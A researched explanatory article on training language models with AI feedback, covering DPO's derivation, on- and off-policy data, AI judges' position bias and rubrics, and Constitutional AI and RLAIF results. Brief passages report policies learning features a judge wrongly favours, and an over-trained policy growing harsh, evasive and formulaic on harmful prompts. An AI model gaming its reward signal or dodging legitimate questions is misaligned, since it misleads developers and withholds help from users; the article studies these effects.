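# Training language models on fresh AI feedback: RLAIF, online AI feedback and the cost of judging responses

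## Preference training, DPO and on-policy data

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that can already write fluent text and adjust it using judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. At first, people supplied these judgments. Today, AI systems label most of the popular preference datasets, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

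Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, normally learns from comparisons collected before training, often between responses that a different model wrote. Other methods have the model write new responses and an AI system judge them during training. The two main ones are RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and OAIF (online AI feedback). Both share most of their mathematics with DPO and with the older reinforcement learning methods that DPO simplified.

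### Policies, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to imitate example responses. This requires somebody to write good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also rarely come down to one correct text.

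A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only which answer the user preferred, not why or by how much.

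The Bradley–Terry model turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The judge then picks A with probability σ(1), or about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3 it would pick A 95 times in 100, and with no gap, 50 times. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

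Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The formula also forces all preferences into a single ranking, which a group of people may not have. In Zeng and colleagues' example, one person ranks three answers C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the group's preferences, because two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

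### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that DPO set out to simplify. Developers first make an SFT model. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect human labels, and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training makes the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed labels as high as possible, which means minimising the average of

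−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

where y_w is the winning response, y_l the losing one, and φ stands for the reward model's parameters.

In the last step the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

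E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

with the responses y drawn from π itself. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of divergence.

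*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two purposes for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The whole procedure takes a lot of computation because it involves several models and the policy must keep generating text throughout training.

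### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives the full proof, which rearranges the objective into the negative of a KL divergence between π and the distribution above, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

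Suppose again that there are two responses, A and B, with rewards of 2 and 1, and that no others are possible. The reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. With β = 1, A gets a weight of 0.2 × e², about 1.48, and B gets 0.8 × e, about 2.17. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.65, gives A a probability of 40% and B 60%. B remains more likely even though A has the higher reward, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is strong. Halving β raises A's probability to 65%, and lowering β to 0.1 raises it above 99.9%.

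With real language Z(x) is out of reach, since it runs over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term now depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. In the example above, with β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.405 / 0.2) = 0.70 for A and log(0.595 / 0.8) = −0.30 for B. The difference is 1.00, the same as between the original rewards.

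What remains is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π_r and fit it to the labels directly. The DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

DPO uses an ordinary classification loss. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the current policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. Computing the loss doesn't require the model to generate text. In a test of summarising Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

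### What "no reward model" means

DPO learns a reward, even though people often describe it as needing no reward model. There is no separate reward network to train, store and run, but the quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) is itself a reward, and training fits it to the labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss that a reward model would use. Lambert says this is frequently misunderstood. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function differs from one of this form only by a term that depends only on the prompt, so the form excludes nothing that matters.

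Two models that can represent the same rewards may still learn different ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss. The implicit models were typically worse at ranking responses outside their training data, especially when those responses were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did about as well as the explicit models or better. The researchers attribute the weakness to the fact that the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the reward for one wording of an answer may therefore leave the reward for another wording unchanged, or even lower it.

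Results on the *RMGAP* benchmark (2026) support the same conclusion. The implicit reward of Tülu 3, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size and family, averaged 68.0. The two models were trained on different data, so the form of the reward does not explain the whole gap.

A policy's implicit reward can also be much better at ranking responses than the policy is at writing them. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them. This is one reason to check what a DPO model writes as well as how it ranks responses.

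### Who wrote the responses, and when the labels came

Much of the literature conflates the question of which model wrote the responses with the question of when they were judged. Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current version of the policy, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Feedback is online if a judge or reward model gives it on newly sampled responses during training, and offline if it was fixed before training.

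Online feedback and on-policy data usually go together, but they don't always. If developers sample pairs from their own SFT model, have people label them all, and then run DPO, the labels are offline. The responses are on-policy only for the first step, because the first update changes the model. Conversely, a judge could label a mixture of new and stored responses during training, which would make the feedback online but the data partly off-policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out both distinctions and describes this second combination as possible but rare.

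Other papers use "online" and "on-policy" more loosely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) counts preferences from "the current (or a recent) policy" as online. *P²-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for reducing hallucination, calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it any non-trivial probability, whoever wrote it. Much ordinary offline data would meet that definition. A claim that on-policy data helps can therefore mean different things in different papers.

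The table sorts the main methods by the strict definitions, largely following Guo and colleagues.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When the feedback comes | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Often another model (off-policy) | Before training (offline) | No |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | The policy, in successive batches (on-policy) | During training, from the reward model (online) | Yes |
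| RLHF, reinforcement learning step | The current policy (on-policy) | During training, from a reward model built on human labels (online) | Yes |
| RLAIF, standard form | The current policy (on-policy) | During training, from a reward model built on AI labels (online) | Yes |
| OAIF | The current policy (on-policy) | During training, from an AI judge that compares two new responses at each step (online) | No |

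Three of the rows need a qualification. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes iterative DPO as only partly online, because the data arrive in batches between model updates. In RLHF and RLAIF, the online feedback consists of the reward model's scores, but the human or AI labels used to train the reward model are usually as old as the labels in offline DPO.

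### Two distribution shifts

Offline DPO trains a model on responses from a different distribution than the one the trained model will generate. Guo and colleagues divide this mismatch into two parts.

The initial shift exists before training starts if a different model wrote the data. This was the case in the first DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues used summarisation labels for samples from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model, and the responses in their 170,000 dialogues came from an unknown model. For the dialogues, they first fine-tuned the starting model on the winning responses to make its outputs more like the data.

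Training itself causes the gradual shift. Even if the SFT model wrote every response in the dataset, each update moves the policy a little further from the SFT model, while the dataset stays fixed. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses does not prevent this.

Guo and colleagues tested for a mismatch directly by computing the probability that GPT-2 Large assigned to its own summaries and to those from the much stronger PaLM 2-S. The PaLM summaries had clearly lower probability. This is unsurprising for two such different models, and the test covers only the initial shift. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) mapped responses by their numerical representations and found that a model's new responses fell in a different region from both the winners and the losers in the offline data. A weak judge trained on the offline data was poor at distinguishing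 between the new responses.

The mismatch matters because the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response A and the rejected response B 10% each, and spreads the other 80% over unlabelled responses. Training then lowers A to 5% and B to 1%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though A is now half as likely as before. The lost probability has moved to the unlabelled responses, which may be good or terrible. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and offers this as a possible reason why online methods can do better.

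Zeng and colleagues give an extreme example with three responses, in which the reference policy gives the third zero probability and the only preference label ranks the first above the second. The RLHF solution puts all the probability on the first response, but the DPO loss is equally low if nearly all of it goes to the third. *P²-DPO* argues the opposite, that DPO cannot teach a model any response the reference policy would never produce. That is true of the exact solution to the RLHF objective, where a reference probability of zero stays zero, but not of the DPO loss on a limited dataset, because the loss does not penalize responses outside the listed pairs.

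Kim and colleagues calculate how many more comparisons training can require when the data is fixed. The number depends on coverage, which is roughly how well samples from one policy reveal the differences that matter to the target policy; a larger constant C means poorer coverage. In the worst case, a learner limited to pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce its error to ε. On-policy DPO with sufficiently large batches needs about C · log(1/ε), because each improved policy generates more informative data for the next round. For an error of 0.01, ignoring other constant factors, that is 10,000 × C comparisons with fixed data and roughly 5 × C with on-policy data. The theorem assumes a simple class of policies and a judge whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and no real AI judge meets the second condition.

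It is less clear how much of this applies in practice. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers ran a controlled comparison and found that online methods did clearly better, but that data coverage alone could not convincingly explain the advantage. Some developers do well without any on-policy data. Lambert reports that two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, were trained on pairs in which the winning response came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the losing one from its 0.6-billion-parameter version. The theory behind that choice, Delta Learning, holds that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

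A reward model lets the policy train on its own new responses, but the reward model itself learned from older ones, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like them. Labelling the new responses directly would avoid this but require more labels. Guo and colleagues saw a model's behaviour change after about 2,000 training steps, which took some 256,000 samples. They considered human labelling on that scale prohibitively expensive, so they used another language model to do the labelling.

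## How an AI judge labels a pair of responses

Guo and colleagues took their labelling procedure from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of AI feedback on summaries and dialogue. In both papers the judge was a language model that had not been trained for the task, so the prompt had to explain what makes a response better.

### From a prompt to a label

The prompt opens with instructions. Lee and colleagues tried a short version that asked which of two summaries was better, and a detailed one that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as a guide for human annotators would. One or more solved examples may follow. The prompt then presents the original text, the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=" for the judge to complete.

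If the judge's prompt doesn't rule out a bad behavior, the policy can learn it. In early experiments on helpfulness, Guo and colleagues found that the policy tended to write the user's next message after its own, such as "That's very helpful, thank you!" They stopped this by instructing the judge to count such responses as unhelpful.

The judge doesn't need to write out its answer. The procedure reads off only the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. Suppose their log-probabilities are −0.4 and −1.8. These correspond to probabilities of 67% and 17%, with the other 16% spread over tokens that aren't valid answers. The softmax rescales the two so that they add up to one:

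p(1) = e^(−0.4) / (e^(−0.4) + e^(−1.8)) = 0.80

The soft label is then 0.80 for the first response and 0.20 for the second. A hard label records only that the first response won.

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, using the cross-entropy loss

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

where p is the label for response A and Δ is A's reward minus B's. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, so a label of 0.80 pulls the gap in reward towards 1.39. A hard label sets p to 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. That loss keeps pushing the gap wider, however slight the judge's preference was. Guo and colleagues used the probabilities to pick a winner and a loser, the form that the standard DPO loss requires. A preference of 0.51 then counts as much as one of 0.99.

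Lee and colleagues also tested having the judge first explain in writing which summary was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt and read off the two probabilities as before. The explanations were sometimes wrong. In one case the judge rejected a summary for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

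Reasoning before the verdict moves a judge's soft labels closer to hard labels. The judge has usually decided in its reasoning, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the verdict token merely repeats that decision. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. When GPT-4o compared two responses without reasoning, its label had an average standard deviation of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. With reasoning, this fell to 0.002, so the labels were almost hard.

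Developers who use a commercial judge may not see the probabilities. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, most of which did not expose them. Even when available, the probabilities can poorly reflect what a small model has computed. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whether science answers met specific criteria. They compared its "Yes" and "No" probabilities with GPT-4o's labels using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both answers equal weight. The probabilities scored 0.449, while a simple classifier trained on the same model's internal activations scored 0.835.

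### Position bias and asking twice

A judge may favour a response because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to query the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the two labels. Suppose response A gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Its average is 0.625, so A still wins, but by less than in the first ordering.

In this example, position matters more than quality. If position shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, coming first adds 0.79 to A's log-odds and coming second subtracts 0.79, while A's advantage in quality adds only 0.59.

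Averaging the probabilities also keeps information that counting verdicts would lose. The judge picked A once and B once, so a count gives a tie. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on RewardBench with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before taking a verdict.

If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, response A gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5. Averaging removes the position bias, but the result doesn't show which response is better, and the developer has paid for two calls instead of one. Using the 0.5 as a soft label for a reward model also does some harm. The loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so training pushes the rewards together even if one response is far better. In its benchmark tests, *Open Rubric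 System* (2026) declares a winner only if both orders agree, and otherwise records a tie. For DPO, a developer would have to discard a tied pair or choose a winner at random.

The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task, so measuring the bias once and subtracting it, though cheaper, may not work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs on which the same model's verdict depended on the order, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) saw a similar reversal in GPT-5.4-mini. When its verdicts on the two orders conflicted, it nearly always favoured the first text when comparing reading passages and the second when comparing student essays.

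Repeating the question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it was also the most position-biased of the 21 judges they tested, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

How much this matters depends on which verdicts flip. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, changed its verdict in 78% of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the human ranking almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (0.68 against 0.69). Brocai and Becker argue that a flipped verdict on a close pair does little harm, since it counts as a tie after averaging.

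Their argument is about ranking a fixed set of texts. The order in which the judge sees the responses is probably a bigger problem in preference training, because two responses sampled from the same policy are often similar in quality, and order is most likely to determine the label on such pairs. Swapping the order also doesn't correct a judge's preference for long responses or for its own writing.

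### What Lee and colleagues measured

Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, as judges of Reddit post summaries. They compared the judges' choices with human labels and recorded how often a judge preferred the same position after they swapped the order of the two summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position preferred after a swap |
|---|---|---|
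| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the smallest judge supplied a weak signal. The direction of the bias also changed with size. When the models stuck to one position, the large one chose the first in 94% of cases and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

Earlier research had put agreement between human annotators on this dataset at 73–77%, so the large judge seems about as reliable as a person. The comparison may overstate the judge's reliability, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the annotators had been highly confident. Guo and colleagues later measured 73.2% agreement for the same model and task with the detailed instructions and no reasoning, compared with the 77.4% that Lee and colleagues had reported for that prompt. The gap could be because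 the two teams kept different pairs. On dialogue, Lee and colleagues found lower agreement, roughly 67–72% with every prompt they tried.

Changes to the prompt had smaller effects than the size of the judge:

- **Reasoning** raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with the short instructions, and from 77.4% to 78.0% with the detailed ones. On dialogue it added about one point with the short instructions and almost nothing with the detailed ones.
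- **Solved examples** helped only when the judge was rating harmlessness, where two of them raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. On summaries, eight examples lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%.
- **Repeated sampling** made the labels worse. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations gave between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, against 78.0% for one explanation generated without randomness. They suspected that random sampling produced poorer explanations.

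### How well newer judges do

Since then, judges have become much better at recognising correct answers, but only slightly better at predicting which answer people prefer. Norman and colleagues compared judges released between 2024 and early 2026 on two benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot responses human experts preferred. JudgeBench labels responses for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The table shows results for five of their 21 judges.

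| Judge | Released | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Agreement with known answers (JudgeBench) | Excess choices of one position (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
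| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |

All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, but their JudgeBench scores ranged from 65% to 96%. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might do better in normal use. Position bias persists, but it is now tiny in some judges.

Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's skill. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% raw agreement and this kappa to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from pairs that people called ties,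 which the 85% figure leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do on matters of taste. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies in which people and AI judges had rated code summaries, commit messages and code readability. All six human raters gave the same score for how well a commit message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. To set a standard for the judges, He and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the other raters. The best judge from each original study fell below this standard overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

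Pooling several judges doesn't necessarily help. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared AI judges' labels with human preferences between responses that contained advertising, with a tie as a third option. A majority vote of eight judges matched the human label only about half the time, and a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did better.

Judges score much higher when the right label is clearer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 94–98% for recent judges on a "near-agreement" subset of its benchmark. Longer prompts still have mixed effects, as they did for PaLM 2. The longest prompt lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 97.4% to 93.5% but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 93.7% to 94.7%.

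*OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on computer-use tasks, describes about 90% accuracy as a common working requirement for rewards used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 89.7%. None of Norman and colleagues' judges reached 90% agreement with people on MT-Bench, so such a requirement makes sense only for tasks with a right answer.

### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

A judge can also score each response separately, or check it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The formats differ in how much information reaches the training loss.

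| Format | What the judge returns | What the loss can use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The probability that A is better than B | A winner and a loser, or a soft preference | Whether either response is any good |
| Individual score | A rating of one response, such as 1 to 10 | A reward, or a pair with a known gap in score | The reasons for the rating |
| Rubric | A yes or no for each criterion | A weighted total, or a separate reward for each criterion | Anything the criteria don't cover |

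Comparisons suit DPO and reward models, whose losses need only the order of two responses, but they don't measure how good either response is. A score does, and d-RLAIF uses it directly as the reward. Scores can also be used for DPO by treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

A judge that scores responses in whole numbers often gives both the same score. Wang and colleagues found that, on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama 3.1 8B tied 35%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, can break many of these ties. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 for one response, and 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 for the other, the most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1. On the tied pairs, comparing these averages was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% accurate for Llama.

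Whether comparing or scoring responses is more accurate depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% by comparing responses and 88.0% by scoring them, while Llama reached 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be a stronger model to make good use of seeing both responses at once.

Pairwise comparisons may also be easier to exploit than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with distractors, which are features that judges tend to favor even though they don't make a response better. The distractors flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. This is a serious weakness in a training signal because the policy can learn to produce the features the judge favors.

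Scoring responses one at a time avoids bias from the order of the responses, but the order in which the possible scores are listed can still affect the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour scores in certain positions in the list, and that the favoured positions differ between models. Varying the order so that each score appeared equally often in each position improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, compared with asking the same number of times in a fixed order. The other four tests were inconclusive.

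With a rubric, the judge answers a separate question for each criterion, and a common way to combine the answers is a weighted average:

s(x, y) = Σ w_j p_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and p_j is either 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, or the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Response A meets the first and third and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Response B meets the second and third and scores 3/6, or 0.50. The pair is therefore labelled as a preference for A, and the rubric also shows that A failed the second criterion. Rubric scores can be converted into a pairwise label, but a pairwise label can't be converted back into rubric scores because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it does not show which aspects of a response are right or wrong. Human preference data can still help to train a rubric judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026)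 rewards the judge when its separate scores put two responses in the order people chose.

Rubric judgments seem fairly reliable when the criteria are concrete. When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand, they agreed with about 91% by weight, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity. Small errors add up if a response must meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria a response meets, and its errors are independent, it will reject a perfect response to a ten-item rubric about 40% of the time. For this reason, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 as its judge over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed slightly more closely with legal experts (a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715) but was much more likely to be too strict than too lenient.

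A weighted average also discards some of the rubric's detail. With the weights above, a response that meets only the first criterion scores 0.50, the same as response B, although the two meet none of the same criteria. A loss computed only from the total treats them as equal. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes several attempts to keep more of this detail, including the Open Rubric System, in which the judge compares two responses criterion by criterion and a separate step combines the results.

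## RLAIF with a reward model and with direct scores

RLAIF began as the second half of a procedure called Constitutional AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and a few solved examples. Language models produced all the harmlessness labels instead.

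### Constitutional AI

The procedure starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, criticises its answer against one principle, and then rewrites it. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and advises against it in the revised answer.

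Bai and colleagues collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each revision. A language model had written about three quarters of the prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first.

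In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. An AI judge compares them as options A and B using a randomly chosen principle, such as which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for A and B become a soft label. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model. People therefore supplied over 40% of the preference data in the original RLAIF experiment.

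Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge reasoned first, its labels were almost hard, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting those labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, which reduces the gap between two rewards that a label of 0.99 would train towards from 4.6 to 0.41.

Human raters found the resulting policy more harmless than both the fine-tuned model it started from and RLHF models trained on human harmlessness labels. Some of the gap with the RLHF models may come from a change in rating instructions rather than from the use of AI labels. In the final tests, the researchers told raters to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The human labels behind the RLHF models were collected earlier, without that instruction, and probably rewarded dodging.

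Too much training also made the policy overly harsh with some users and led it to answer most harmful prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### Standard RLAIF

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels are as good as human ones while holding nearly everything else fixed. They had PaLM 2 Large label response pairs from existing datasets that already had human labels. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so the judge was much larger than the model it helped train.

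For summaries, the procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on Reddit posts and their summaries, which gives the SFT model.
2. Have the judge label pairs of summaries from a dataset of 92,000 comparisons.
3. Train a reward model on the soft labels.
4. Have the policy summarise new posts, score each summary with the reward model, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

The last step used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. A second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the text written so far. The loss for one response is

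−Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) · (r − V_t)

where y_t is the token at position t, r is the reward for the whole response, and V_t is the value model's prediction at that position. Suppose a summary earns 0.8 when the value model predicted 0.5 throughout. Each token then gets a weight of 0.3, and the update makes all of them more likely. If the summary had earned 0.2, the weight would be −0.3 and the update would make them less likely.

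Lee and colleagues combined this with a KL penalty, so that the policy maximises

(1 − β) · E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_SFT)

with β = 0.05. Dividing through by 0.95 gives the RLHF objective in its usual form, with a β of about 0.053.

The current policy writes the summaries in the fourth step, so they are on-policy, but the reward model's training data are not. Lee and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the reward model learns from samples of the initial policy and becomes stale as the policy changes. The data for their own reward models were off-policy even before training began, because several different models had written the summaries in the dataset and the dialogues came from an existing collection. Bai and colleagues had avoided this initial mismatch by using the same model to write the pairs and to start reinforcement learning.

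| Method | Responses that the AI judge sees | Responses that update the policy | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Pairs from the starting policy | The current policy's | Reward model trained on AI and human labels |
| Standard RLAIF, as Lee and colleagues ran it | Pairs from existing datasets | The current policy's | Reward model trained on AI labels |
| d-RLAIF | The current policy's | The current policy's | The judge's own score |

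### What human raters preferred

Lee and colleagues had people rank the different policies' responses, without ties. For harmlessness, many pairs of responses were equally safe, so the raters marked each response separately as harmful or harmless. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 inputs.

| Measure | Result | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
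| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses from SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses from RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses from RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

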